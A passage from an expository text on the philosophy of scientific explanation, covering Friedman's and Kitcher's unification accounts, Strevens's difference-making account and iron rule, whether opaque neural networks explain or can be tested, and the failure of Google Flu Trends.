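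Friedman calls this kind of understanding global because it depends on the whole set of accepted facts. He uses this to answer the old complaint that science only exchanges one mystery for another. The behaviour of molecules may be as mysterious as that of gases, but there are fewer mysteries than before.

### Counting laws

To make this precise, Friedman needed a way to count laws, because otherwise someone could join Boyle's law and Graham's law with the word "and" and claim to have reduced two laws to one. We can't count the joined sentence as two laws just because it is equivalent to two sentences, since every law is equivalent to two sentences. The kinetic theory, for example, is equivalent to the pair "Boyle's law holds" and "if Boyle's law holds, then so does the kinetic theory".

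Friedman's solution is to count only statements that scientists could accept independently. One statement is acceptable independently of another if some grounds are sufficient for accepting the first but not the second. For example, measurements of pressure and volume are grounds for Boyle's law but not for Graham's. By contrast, the only reason to believe "if Boyle's law holds, then so does the kinetic theory" may be that one already believes the kinetic theory.

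A partition of a law is a set of statements that together are equivalent to it, each acceptable independently of it. A law that has no partition is atomic. To count a set of laws, we find the smallest set of atomic laws equivalent to it. If we treat the kinetic theory as atomic, the results are:

| Accepted laws | Smallest equivalent set of atomic laws | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Boyle's law, Graham's law | Boyle's law, Graham's law | 2 |
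| The same two laws and the sentence joining them | Boyle's law, Graham's law | 2 |
| The same two laws and the kinetic theory | The kinetic theory | 1 |

On this definition, one law explains another if the second follows from the first and is acceptable independently of it, and if adding the first to the set of its independently acceptable consequences lowers their count. The kinetic theory therefore explains Boyle's law, but the joined sentence does not.

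The derivation of Boyle's law also relied on the assumption connecting temperature with the energy of molecules. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, point out that if each derived law needed a separate connecting assumption, the count could go up, with two laws replaced by one theory and two assumptions. This is less of a problem for gases, because a single assumption about temperature works for all the laws listed above.

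Philip Kitcher found a more damaging problem in 1976. On Friedman's definition only atomic laws can explain, but scientists often explain things by combining laws that they accept on separate grounds. If helium doubles its volume while no heat enters or leaves, its pressure falls to about 32 per cent of its original value. Boyle's law, which assumes a constant temperature, would give 50 per cent. Physicists explain the larger fall by combining the gas law with the conservation of energy, and the combination is not atomic. Friedman's own example seems open to the same objection, since astronomers had grounds for accepting the laws of mechanics before anyone applied them to gases.

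Roche and Sober think they can fix this problem with the definition by requiring every term in the explaining law to matter to the deduction. Boyle's law and the conservation of energy can then jointly explain the fall in pressure, but "Boyle's law and Graham's law" still cannot explain Boyle's law, because Graham's law plays no part in that deduction. *Explanation, Unification, & Content* (Gemes, 1994) had proposed a different repair, but Roche and Sober reply that it still prevents joined laws from explaining anything.

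Their own objection is that Friedman's account makes explanation depend on what evidence a community has. Suppose a community had good evidence for the kinetic theory and learned of Boyle's and Graham's laws only by deriving them from it. Neither law would then be acceptable independently of the theory, so the theory would explain neither, though it would explain both to a community that had first established them by measurement. But Friedman had insisted that explanation be objective. To avoid this problem, he could count two laws as independent whenever there *could* be evidence for one without the other. Boyle's law would then split into a law for gases in glass vessels and a law for all other gases. Every law can be split in a similar way, so no law would be atomic and none would explain anything. The count of independent laws may still measure how much a particular community gains from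 a theory, since that depends on what its members already knew, but it is hard to see how it could define explanation.

### Kitcher's argument patterns

In 1981 Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument in place of laws. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, gives the fuller version of 1989. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling the blanks, and a note of which sentences are premises and which follow from them. One of his examples is how nineteenth-century chemists explained why the elements in a compound always have the same ratio of weights:

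| Sentence with blanks | Water | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Compound Z of X and Y has the formula XₚYq | Water is H₂O | Carbon dioxide is CO₂ |
| The atomic weight of X is x and that of Y is y | Hydrogen 1, oxygen 16 | Carbon 12, oxygen 16 |
| Therefore the weights of X and Y in Z are in the ratio px : qy | 2 × 1 : 1 × 16, or 1 : 8 | 1 × 12 : 2 × 16, or 3 : 8 |

According to the instructions, the capital letters stand for substances, p and q for whole numbers, and x and y for real numbers. The first two lines are premises and the third follows from them.

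Kitcher holds that the patterns that explain are those that best unify everything scientists accept. A set of patterns unifies better the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it contains, and the more stringent they are. A pattern is more stringent the harder its instructions are to satisfy. If a chemist could choose any numbers for p and q afresh for each compound, the pattern would allow any ratio. Kitcher gives no general rule for weighing stringency against the number of patterns or conclusions. He hopes that some set of patterns will always combine the merits of its rivals, but admits that he doesn't know whether one will.

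Even the whole-number version leaves some freedom in choosing formulas. A chemist who thinks water is HO and gives oxygen an atomic weight of 8 also gets 1 : 8, and Kitcher notes that early chemists disagreed widely about formulas. Chemists later reduced this freedom with rules about valence, roughly the number of bonds an atom can form, and then explained those rules by the arrangement of electrons. The kinetic theory also helps to decide between the formulas, because it implies that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. Two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen, so water must contain two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, provided that the molecules of both gases have the same number of atoms.

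Patterns can unify a field that has hardly any general laws. Early geneticists explained the traits of peas with a pattern that included Mendel's rules for how parents pass on genes. When they found that genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, they replaced the rule that different genes are passed on independently with a blank for the strength of the link. Later they also put a blank in place of the rule that a parent's two copies of a gene are equally likely to be passed on. By then, Kitcher says, it was hard to find any general law about the transmission of genes, yet geneticists could handle more cases. If he is right, the lack of a stated law does not by itself prevent a trained model from explaining.

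### Patterns that explain nothing

The simplest pattern is "α, therefore α", where α can be any accepted statement. This one pattern yields every accepted conclusion. Kitcher can reply that it has no stringency, but Gijsbers (2011) describes a way around this reply in *Explanation and determination*. Any good pattern, such as the one for compounds, can be replaced with "α, therefore α", where α must be one of the original pattern's conclusions. The new pattern has the same conclusions and is at least as stringent, but it uses each conclusion to explain itself.

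Kitcher anticipated this in 1981 by ruling that a pattern unifies only spuriously if it could yield any sentence once its filling instructions were relaxed. Gijsbers answers with the pattern "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon". However far we relax the instructions, it yields only sentences of the form "α is bigger than the moon", so it passes Kitcher's test even though it explains nothing.

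Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid the problem by keeping track of premises as well as patterns. As Gijsbers describes their account, a new basic hypothesis counts against unification, more heavily if it is complex, and each observation that scientists can derive from something else counts in favour. Deriving a fact from itself adds nothing, because the fact is still among the premises. This returns to Friedman's original idea of reducing what people have to accept, and it seems the better approach.

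### Coincidences and causes

Some good explanations do not unify. Roche and Sober give the example of a red rose and a red fire hydrant, which have the same colour for unrelated reasons, so the right explanation explains each colour separately. Roche and Sober suspect that unification seems essential to explanation partly because unifying hypotheses are often more likely to be true or to predict well. These are reasons to believe a hypothesis, which are distinct from what it explains.

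In *Newton's Notion and Practice of Unification*, Ducheyne tests Kitcher's account on Newton, whose mechanics is the standard example of unification. At Batsha, a harbour in what is now Vietnam, the water stays still on the day after the moon crosses the equator. Newton explained this by supposing that two equal tides reach the harbour by different routes, six hours apart, and cancel each other out. Ducheyne argues that the causes at work in each harbour explain its tides, and that no single pattern covers them all. Kitcher could add a blank to the pattern for the local channels, much as geneticists added one for linked genes. But each added blank makes the pattern less stringent, and Kitcher gives no rule for when there are too many.

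The most serious objection is that unification leaves out the direction of causation. Hempel's account allowed a flagpole's height to be explained by deducing it from the length of its shadow, and counting patterns may not do any better. Kitcher replies that we already explain the sizes of flagpoles, mountains and animals with a single pattern, which traces how each object came into being and what has happened to it since. Deriving heights from shadows as well would add a pattern, and using only shadows would leave the sizes of objects in the dark unexplained, because they cast no shadows.

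One could object that something in the dark would still cast a shadow if someone lit it. Kitcher applies this idea to other cases. To cast a shadow, a sheet of clear glass would need a coat of paint, a star would need something to block its own light, and an embryo's gut would have to be unrolled. A single pattern called "disposition to cast a shadow" that covered all these cases would really be many patterns, and Kitcher forbids such artificial groupings. He argues similarly that a pattern based on hexing covers only hexed salt, while the chemical pattern covers all salt. His defence thus depends on a prior standard for which groupings are natural.

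Kitcher accepts that the pole causes the shadow but, contrary to the usual view, holds that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". He thinks people learn what causes what from a community that has long been unifying its beliefs. Gijsbers argues that unification cannot account for the difference between past and future, and gases illustrate the difficulty. If we know the current positions and velocities of all the molecules in a sealed box, we can use the laws of mechanics to calculate their positions a second later or, by the same steps, a second earlier. A pattern that runs backwards in time covers as many cases as one that runs forwards, is as stringent, and needs no artificial grouping. Yet where the molecules will be in a second does not explain where they are now.

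### What a trained model would have to do

Suppose a neural network accurately predicts the pressures, leak rates and heat capacities of many gases. To unify these phenomena in Friedman's sense, it must contain an assumption that implies the separate regularities and cannot be split into independently supported pieces, one for each regularity. To unify them in Kitcher's sense, the network must reach its answers about pressures and leaks by the same few steps, under rules strict enough to exclude most wrong answers.

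A network can be accurate without meeting either condition. The single sentence "this network's predictions about gases are correct" implies all the regularities. But testing the predictions for one quantity, such as pressure or leak rate, supports only the part of the statement about that quantity, so by Friedman's count the statement is several laws joined by "and". The network might even consist of separate sub-networks that have nothing in common except being stored in the same file.

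A test could check whether the network relies on something shared by the three kinds of measurement. In the kinetic theory, the mass of a molecule affects both how fast a gas leaks and how much heat it takes to warm a gram of it. An argon atom is ten times as heavy as a helium atom, so argon should leak about 3.2 times more slowly and need a tenth as much heat per gram. Researchers could train the network on all three kinds of measurement for most gases but only on leak rates for argon, then have it predict argon's heat capacity per gram. A correct prediction would be evidence, though not conclusive, that the network uses leak rates to estimate something like mass. It might instead have learned a direct correlation between leak rates and heat capacities, without representing anything that also bears on pressure.

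Compressing data is close to unifying them, since it replaces many observations with a short description, but the shortest description can leave out the theory that explains the data. Schurz and Lambert's system of costs and gains looks much like a measure of how briefly the data can be described. Suppose a file contains a thousand measurements of the pressure and volume of one gas at one temperature. With Boyle's law, we can delete the pressures and keep only the volumes, one constant and some small corrections for measurement error. Adding the kinetic theory would make the file longer, because it gives the same pressures. The shortest file therefore contains Boyle's law but not the theory that explains it. The kinetic theory begins to save space only when the file also includes other phenomena, such as leak rates and heat capacities.

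Friedman made a similar distinction in correspondence with Wesley Salmon, which Roche and Sober quote. If people have tested two halves of a generalisation separately, he wrote, the generalisation does not explain them and is "just a summary of what we already know". Compression also does not show which way causation runs. A surveyor with a list of flagpoles, their shadows and the height of the sun can delete either the poles or the shadows and recover them from the rest. The two resulting files are about equally short, so the surveyor cannot tell from their length that the poles explain the shadows.

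## Strevens on causes and empirical tests: the nature of heat

Hempel and Kitcher both tried to define explanation without assuming any facts about causes, and the flagpole example was a problem for both accounts. The philosopher Michael Strevens starts from causes. In *Depth* (2008), he argues that to explain an event is to identify the causes that made a difference to whether it happened. In a later book on scientific method, he argues that scientists need to agree on very little except how to test their hypotheses. That book uses a much less demanding standard of explanation, so a model could meet it and still fail the one in *Depth*.

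### Finding what made a difference

Almost everything near an event has some influence on it. If a jar breaks, the gravity of everyone standing nearby changes the paths of the fragments very slightly, but nobody would mention this in explaining why the jar broke. In *Depth*, a short summary of his book of the same name, Strevens (2011) distinguishes factors that affect *how* an event happens from those that affect *whether* it happens. Only the latter belong in the explanation.

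To find them, Strevens begins with a causal model, a set of true statements from which it follows that the event occurred. He deletes every statement the deduction can do without, and makes the others as general as he can without breaking the deduction. Whatever is left made a difference. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, gives the example of someone who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. With a bystander added, the procedure goes like this:

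| Statement in the model | If we delete it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ball weighed exactly 2 kg | It might have weighed 2 g and bounced off | Loosen to "between 1 and 10 kg" |
| The thrower gave it a certain speed and direction | It might have missed | Loosen to any throw that hits the jar hard enough |
| Gravity had a certain strength | The ball might have dropped short | Loosen to a range of strengths |
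| Nothing blocked the ball | Someone might have caught it | Keep |
| A bystander's gravity pulled on the ball | The jar still breaks | Delete |

Deleting a statement is different from denying it. When we delete the statement about gravity, we leave the strength of gravity open and do not suppose that there is none. The ball's weight has an upper limit of 10 kg because nobody could throw a much heavier ball. So the jar broke because a fairly heavy ball hit it hard, and the ball's exact weight made no difference.

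Strevens's procedure correctly counts the first throw as making a difference even if a second person was ready to throw another ball had the first one missed. The breaking can be deduced from true statements about the first throw without mentioning the second person. It can't be deduced in the same way from the second ball, because that would require the false statement that the second ball reached the jar. A simpler test is whether the jar would have survived without the first throw. By that test the first throw made no difference, because the jar would have broken anyway.

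Deduction alone would still let in irrelevant facts. Suppose a bystander sneezed before the throw. We can replace "someone threw the ball" with two other true statements, "the bystander sneezed" and "either the bystander did not sneeze or someone threw the ball". Together they imply that someone threw the ball, so we can no longer delete the sneeze without breaking the deduction. Strevens excludes such cases by requiring every step of the deduction to correspond to a causal link in the world. This requirement also rules out explaining the flagpole's height by its shadow, since the shadow has no effect on the pole. In the hexed salt example, the deletion procedure is enough to remove the hex. Strevens's requirement means he has to assume facts about causal influence. He takes them from fundamental physics and leaves other philosophers to say what they consist in.

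The account also justifies ignoring the size of molecules and the forces between them in the derivation of Boyle's law. Real molecules collide constantly, but Strevens argues that the collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. Leaving them out can even help readers see that they don't matter. At very high pressures the size of the molecules does matter, but there the gas no longer obeys Boyle's law.

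### Cohesion and black boxes

The requirements so far allow a model to be too general. Suppose a rock shatters a window. The statement "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" is also true and implies that the window shattered. It is more general than the statement about the rock, but it is a worse explanation. Strevens therefore requires a model to be cohesive. Roughly, the physical processes that would make the model true must be neighbours, meaning that small steps lead from any one of them to any other. Throws of balls between 1 and 10 kg meet this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* explains that rocks and sonic booms do not.

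Many good explanations seem to break Strevens's requirement of cohesion. Ecologists use a pair of equations, named after Lotka and Volterra, to explain why the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall. The equations apply to both lynxes and ladybirds, which catch their food by very different physical processes. Strevens allows for this with black boxes, which are parts of a system for which scientists state the inputs and outputs but not how they work. Here, ecologists take it for granted that one species eats the other, and explain the rest. Strevens calls what they take for granted a framework, and exempts it from the requirement. But he ranks such explanations below those that also show how the black box works. Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, quotes his remark that anyone who wants full depth "may have to visit many other university departments", ending with physics.

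Potochnik objects that scientists do not act as if they shared this ranking. Biologists explain things by fitness, heritability and camouflage, and seldom try to replace these concepts with physics. Strevens offers little argument for defining cohesion by fundamental physics, apart from the need to exclude explanations like "a rock or a sonic boom". He admits he cannot see how to exclude those while allowing black boxes in explanations of full depth. Potochnik would count explanations with black boxes as full explanations, and let people's interests determine what goes into the box. This fits scientific practice better, but it needs some limit, because otherwise someone with little interest in the details could explain the broken window by "something that breaks windows".

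Strevens holds that the best model balances generality, cohesion and accuracy. Potochnik's review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he doesn't say how to measure them or how much of one is worth giving up for another. For example, he recommends leaving the other planets out of an explanation of Mars's orbit, which makes the explanation slightly less accurate but more general. Potochnik replies that the other planets surely belong in it sometimes, and Strevens offers no calculation to decide when.

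People also call neural networks black boxes, but in a different sense. Strevens's boxes are parts of the system that scientists want to explain, such as the way lynxes catch hares. A network that predicts the number of lynxes is not part of the forest. We could treat it as a claim about the forest, that the number of lynxes depends on earlier numbers in whatever way the network calculates. But then the whole forest would be inside the box, with nothing outside it that could explain the number of lynxes.

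### Two theories of heat

In *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens (2020) claims that modern science owes its success to one rule about how scientists argue over explanations, the "iron rule of explanation". He introduces it in the chapter of the same name with an imaginary dispute between two scientists around 1830.

Scientists once had two rival theories of heat. According to caloric theory, heat is a fluid that flows from warm bodies to cool ones and makes them expand. French scientists used the theory to calculate the speed of sound in air and the rate at which heat flows along a metal rod. According to the kinetic theory, which Friedman later used as his main example of unification, heat is the disordered motion of small particles. The kinetic theory was less exact at the time but explained friction better. Benjamin Thompson, also known as Count Rumford, bored a cannon barrel under water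 with a blunt drill, and the water kept boiling for as long as the drill turned, long after any fluid in the metal should have run out.

Strevens imagines a debate between Professor Capulet, who prefers exact theories and thinks heat is a fluid called caloric, and Professor Montague, who prefers theories that explain a wide range of phenomena and thinks heat is the motion of particles. Capulet objects that the sun's heat crosses empty space, where there is nothing to vibrate. Montague suggests that hot bodies emit rays, which aren't heat but produce it when they strike something. He turned out to be right, but Capulet can fairly complain that he needs both heat and rays, while she needs only one fluid.

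They agree to put a pane of glass in a vacuum chamber and measure whether it slows the heat down. Rays should pass through almost without delay, whereas a fluid should seep through slowly. If there is no delay, Capulet can reply that caloric may pass through glass as easily as a jet of water passes through a fishing net. They would then try a stack of panes, because enough nets should slow even a jet. If there is a long delay, Montague can reply that glass lets light through but blocks heat rays. They would then look for other materials that let the rays through. Glass actually transmits most of the sun's heat but stops nearly all the radiation from a body at the temperature of boiling water. In the 1830s the Italian physicist Macedonio Melloni found that rock salt lets both through.

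Hempel had already recognised that the losing side can blame an auxiliary assumption. Strevens thinks this does little harm, because Capulet and Montague still agree on how to test the new assumption. The iron rule requires scientists to try to settle all their disputes by empirical tests. It also requires that a test between two hypotheses be an experiment or observation with a possible outcome that one hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions can explain, but the other hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions cannot.

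Scientists who follow the rule may disagree about what a result means, but they always have something to do next. Strevens contrasts this with religions and schools of philosophy, which have split into groups with little to say to one another.

### Why explanation has to be shallow

The second clause is useful only if both sides agree on what each hypothesis would explain. In *Explanatory Ore*, another chapter of the book, Strevens describes how such agreement can fail. Aristotle thought the organs of a cuttlefish work together because of its *psuche* (often translated as "soul"), an organising principle. Strevens imagines offering him a microscope to settle the question. In this scenario, Aristotle declines because he thinks physical structure, however fine, is the wrong kind of thing to explain why organs serve the good of the animal.

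Two thousand years later, René Descartes accepted only pushes as causes, and thought he could prove by pure reasoning that nothing moves without contact. He supposed that everything tends to fly away from the Earth and that air tends to do so most strongly, so it rushes up past heavier bodies and forces them down. He and Aristotle could hardly have agreed on a test, since each would have said that the other's causes explained nothing.

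Isaac Newton's theory of gravity did not involve bodies pushing on one another, and the philosopher Leibniz called it "barbaric physics". In a postscript to the 1713 edition of the *Principia*, Newton wrote that he did not know why gravity had its properties and would not guess. It might work by contact or in some stranger way. For him it was enough that gravity existed, followed his laws and accounted for the motions of the planets and the tides. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought Newton had replaced a standard of explanation based on contact with one that accepted action at a distance. Strevens thinks Newton made a larger change and stopped requiring causes to meet any philosophical standard.

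Strevens calls the result shallow explanation. A theory explains whatever follows from its causal principles and the auxiliary assumptions. Nobody has to know how the principles work, or even find them intelligible. The *psuche* would qualify if its supporters stated its observable consequences in enough detail. Strevens also imagines islanders who think a theory explains a fact if the two rhyme, but he excludes rhymes because they aren't causes.

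Strevens's best example is quantum mechanics. Before anyone measures its position, an electron is in a superposition, a kind of mixture of being in many places, and nobody can say what sort of thing this mixture is. But physicists can describe it with a formula called the wave function. They use Schrödinger's equation to work out how the wave function changes, and Born's rule to get the probability of finding the electron in a given place. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein argued about what quantum mechanics meant at conferences in 1927 and 1930, but the new textbooks barely mentioned the dispute, and physicists did not divide into schools with different physics.

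### Private thoughts and public arguments

Strevens calls the rule a "speech code" because it restricts how scientists argue in public, not how they think. Einstein, for example, was free to go on doubting quantum mechanics. Scientists may believe a theory because it is beautiful or suits their religion, but they have to argue for it with evidence. Strevens accepts that the rule looks irrational, since it forbids scientists to use considerations that may well be relevant. He thinks it works because people who want to win, but can't do so by eloquence, will put up with tedious measurements. Andrew Schally, who raced Roger Guillemin to identify hormones made in the brain, estimated that he had processed tissue from 160,000 pigs to get less than a thousandth of a gram of one hormone.

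Strevens quotes the historian Peter Dear, who denies that there are timeless criteria for what satisfies the understanding. Strevens agrees about the centuries before Newton. For the period since, he can answer that the rule requires scientists only to agree on what follows from an explanation, not to find it satisfying.

A harder problem is that scientists often give other reasons in public. Capulet does so when she complains that Montague needs two things where one will do. Supporters of string theory, which nobody has yet tested, have often cited its mathematical elegance. Physics World, in an enthusiastic review, notes that the iron rule lets scientists publish theoretical ideas without evidence if they intend them for empirical testing. That would permit papers on string theory, but not the argument from elegance. Strevens might treat such arguments as breaches of the rule, but if they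 are common, the rule is less binding than he suggests.

It is also unclear how scientists ever come to agree if each interprets the evidence in their own way. Strevens concedes that data are useless without some scheme for interpreting them. He answers that evidence accumulates until one theory explains so much more than its rivals that nearly everyone accepts it, whatever their prejudices. This had happened with heat by about 1850. But such agreement requires scientists' private standards to overlap a good deal, because a scientist who cared nothing for accuracy could keep rejecting the theory forever without breaking the rule.

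### Can an opaque model take part in a test?

Strevens's chapters on the rule do not discuss trained models, so applying the rule to them extends it. Suppose someone trains a neural network on thousands of measurements of heat crossing Montague's vacuum chamber. Given the temperature of the source and the material, thickness and number of the barriers, the network predicts how long the heat will take to arrive. Nobody can follow how it reaches its answers. The training data include no more than three panes of glass at once. For ten panes, the network predicts almost no delay, while Capulet's fishing-net hypothesis predicts a long one. Would measuring the delay be a test between her hypothesis and the network?

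There is a good case that it would. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, shows how to write a network's prediction as an argument. One premise gives the input values, another states that the real system behaves according to the function the network computes, and the predicted value follows from the two. If the second premise is the hypothesis, it implies a short delay, and a long one would refute it. Anyone with a copy of the network can repeat the deduction. If superpositions are acceptable, and even the *psuche* might be, it can hardly matter that nobody understands the function. Nor does it matter whether a person or an agent runs the experiment.

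The objection is that even a shallow explanation has to start from causal principles, and a function that fits the data may not express any. A second network, trained to calculate the source's temperature from the arrival time, might be just as accurate, but it would run from effect to cause, like the surveyor's deduction from the shadow. Beisbart argues that a network may contain a law or information about causes, but that people who have only trained and used it cannot tell whether it does. In quantum mechanics, by contrast, physicists have written down the equation for how a superposition changes, even though they don't know what a superposition is.

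The network's makers would also learn less from a failed prediction than Capulet would. When a result contradicts her prediction, she chooses an assumption to give up, and her choice suggests the next experiment. The network's makers can add the result to the training data and retrain the network. The new version will make new predictions, so testing can continue, but the makers may have no idea what was wrong with the old one.

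The hypothesis "This network predicts the delays correctly" can be tested, but it is not a rival to caloric theory, because Capulet could accept it and add that the network has learned how caloric flows. It becomes a rival to her fishing-net hypothesis if someone adds a causal claim, for example that adding panes while keeping everything else the same changes the delay only as much as the network predicts. The experimenters can test this claim by adding panes, without looking inside the network. If true, it explains the short delay, but only shallowly. The iron rule therefore does not exclude opaque models, provided that someone states which of their inputs are causes. But the network includes no claim about whether heat is a fluid or a motion, so it cannot replace Montague's theory in that dispute.

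The standard in *Depth* is harder to meet. Researchers could delete or vary the network's inputs one at a time, but this would show what makes a difference to its answers, which may not be what makes a difference to the heat. Suppose all the thick barriers in the training data were glass and all the thin ones were rock salt. The network might rely on thickness when only the material matters and, as with the hexed salt, still get a good held-out score. To find out which one matters, someone would have to put a thick slab of rock salt in the chamber.

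## Flu estimates from search queries

Someone who only wants to predict when heat will arrive may not care whether a barrier's thickness or its material makes the difference, as long as thick barriers continue to be made of glass. In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then the editor of the magazine *Wired*, proposed that science adopt this attitude. He claimed in the essay's subtitle that the "data deluge" had made the scientific method obsolete.

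Scientists learn not to draw conclusions from a correlation alone, because it may be a coincidence. They look for a mechanism that could explain it, build a model of that mechanism and test the model. Anderson argued that this procedure has reached its limits in some fields. Physicists cannot afford the experiments that would test their grandest theories, and biologists keep finding that genes interact in more complicated ways than their models allow. Computers can search enormous data sets for patterns without a hypothesis, so, he wrote, "Correlation is enough." Google, for example, ranks web pages by the links that lead to them without analysing why one page is better than another. The biologist Craig Venter sequenced DNA from seawater and discovered thousands of unknown species, although he could say almost nothing about how they live.

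Anderson soon softened his claim in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Search and Destroy*, where he withdrew the word "obsolete" and described data-led science as an additional tool, like the telescope. He said correlations would let people act before they understood, and theory might follow later. His essay quotes Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denies having said this and reports that Anderson later explained, "I was going for a reaction." So perhaps nobody ever sincerely defended the strong claim. Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in November 2008 and ran until 2015, soon became a public test of the weaker claim that a reliable correlation is often all one needs.

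### How Google made the estimates

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on the percentage of visits that are for flu-like illness, and publishes the results one to two weeks later. People who feel ill also search the web, and Google can count searches within about a day. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues used those counts to estimate the CDC's figure.

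They began with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. For each query, they calculated its share of all searches in each week and region. They then tested how well that share alone could estimate the CDC's percentage in each of nine regions, using 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007. They fitted a line to 96 of the weeks, measured the correlation between estimates and official figures on the other 32, and repeated this until they had left out every week once. This gave 36 correlations for each query, four in each region, and they ranked the queries by a kind of average of these correlations.

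To decide how many queries to keep, the researchers added up the top-ranked queries, including more each time, and checked each total against weeks left out of the fitting. The best total used 45 queries, all on topics such as flu symptoms, remedies and complications. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu. One of these was "high school basketball", which made the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. Performance dropped steeply after the 81st query, "oscar nominations", was added.

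The final formula was:

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + error

Here I is the share of doctors' visits that are for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries. Logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and using it keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 per cent. α is the same for the whole country. If it were 1, doubling the odds that a search used one of those queries would double the odds that a visit was for flu-like illness. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted α to 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions. The estimates' average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.90 on those weeks and 0.97 on 42 later weeks that they had not used in any earlier step.

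### Too low, then too high

In the spring of 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1 ("swine flu"), reached the United States, and the formula almost entirely missed it. That September Google introduced a new version with about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original set. It tracked the autumn wave well but greatly overestimated flu in the winter of 2012–13. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) gives the national figures. "Excess" here means the percentage points above the level expected without an epidemic, summed over the weeks of an outbreak.

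| Outbreak | Measure | CDC | Google's estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Peak week (% of visits) | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Spring 2009 | Excess | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Autumn 2009 | Peak week (% of visits) | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 2012–13 | Peak week (% of visits) | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| 2012–13 | Excess | 27.3 | 73.2 |

Google had chosen its queries by correlation, which can be high even when estimates have errors of this size. An estimate that is always double the truth, for example, is perfectly correlated with it. In 2012–13, a straight line relating Google's estimates to the official figures still accounted for 90 per cent of the weekly variation.

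*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by staff of Google and the CDC, examined searches from 2009. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms, made up 48 per cent of those the original formula counted. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the number of flu-like cases would have suggested, while searches for "symptoms of flu" closely tracked the official figures. The original queries were therefore connected with flu, but many of them only with the flu of ordinary winters. The new version relied mainly on searches about symptoms. Its estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.945 with the official figures, compared with 0.29 for the original, but they were not predictions, because Google had used data from that wave to build the new version.

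### Why the estimates failed

Lazer and three co-authors, writing in *Science* (2014), blame two things. The first is what they call "big data hubris", the assumption that large data sets can replace traditional data collection rather than supplement it. Google had 50 million queries to choose from and 1,152 data points to match, so it was very likely to find queries that rose and fell with flu for unrelated reasons. The original formula therefore tracked winter as well as flu.

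They support this by saying that Google's engineers threw out seasonal queries, such as those about basketball. Ginsberg and colleagues instead describe a cutoff chosen by fit, which happened to exclude such queries. They also required each query to match the figures in nine regions, which made coincidences less likely. However, all nine regions have winter at the same time, so the 1,152 points covered only four flu seasons. The CDC had supplied no figures for the weeks outside those seasons. The 42 held-out weeks came mostly from the following winter, so they were much like the slides from the first hospital in the cancer example. The first out-of-distribution test came in the spring of 2009.

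The second problem is that Google kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Either change could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill. Lazer and his co-authors found that searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the errors in the estimates.

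*Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) acknowledges the overestimate, but InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* reports that Google explained it differently, by blaming news coverage. Google corrected for sudden bursts of searches but expected them to last a week at most, and in 2012–13 they lasted for months. Lazer and colleagues object that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, a long time for news coverage to keep searches elevated. They add that the 2009 version had coped with the earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu. This second point is weak because Google built that version partly from data on those years. The first is stronger, but it doesn't show how much of the error each cause produced. Outsiders could not easily find out, because Google never published its list of queries.

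On either explanation, people's searches had causes other than flu, and those causes changed. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that searches by worried but healthy people might inflate the estimates in a pandemic, and that the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alarm. But their formula had no term for worry or recalls. They could foresee such errors because they knew something about why people search, and Anderson thought scientists could do without that knowledge.

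### Was correlation the problem?

The case is a good counterexample to the claim that, with enough data, nobody needs to ask why a correlation holds. It is much weaker evidence that a causal theory would have done better. Lazer and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a simple projection from old CDC figures and the time of year. Their measure of average error was 0.486 for Google, 0.311 for the projection and 0.232 for a combination of the two. The projection contains nothing about infection or immunity. It relies on the correlation between this week's flu and the flu of a few weeks ago, so the method that outperformed Google's was also based on correlation. Since the combination did best, the searches also contained information that the old figures did not.

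Google failed to correct some of the errors in Google Flu Trends that standard statistical methods could have reduced, since the errors in one week helped to predict those in the next. Santillana et al. (2014) proposed a version that reselects its queries and refits its model every week as new CDC figures arrive. This should reduce the errors that occur when people start searching differently, although the model can adjust only after the change shows up in the CDC figures. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) say in *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, that the problems of Google Flu Trends are not inherent to work with big data.

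The data set was also smaller than it sounds, because Google had an enormous number of queries but only a few winters of flu data to match them with. Adding more queries made accidental matches more likely. A problem with a long record of outcomes as well as many possible predictors would be a fairer test of Anderson's claim.

### Andrews on the theory-free ideal

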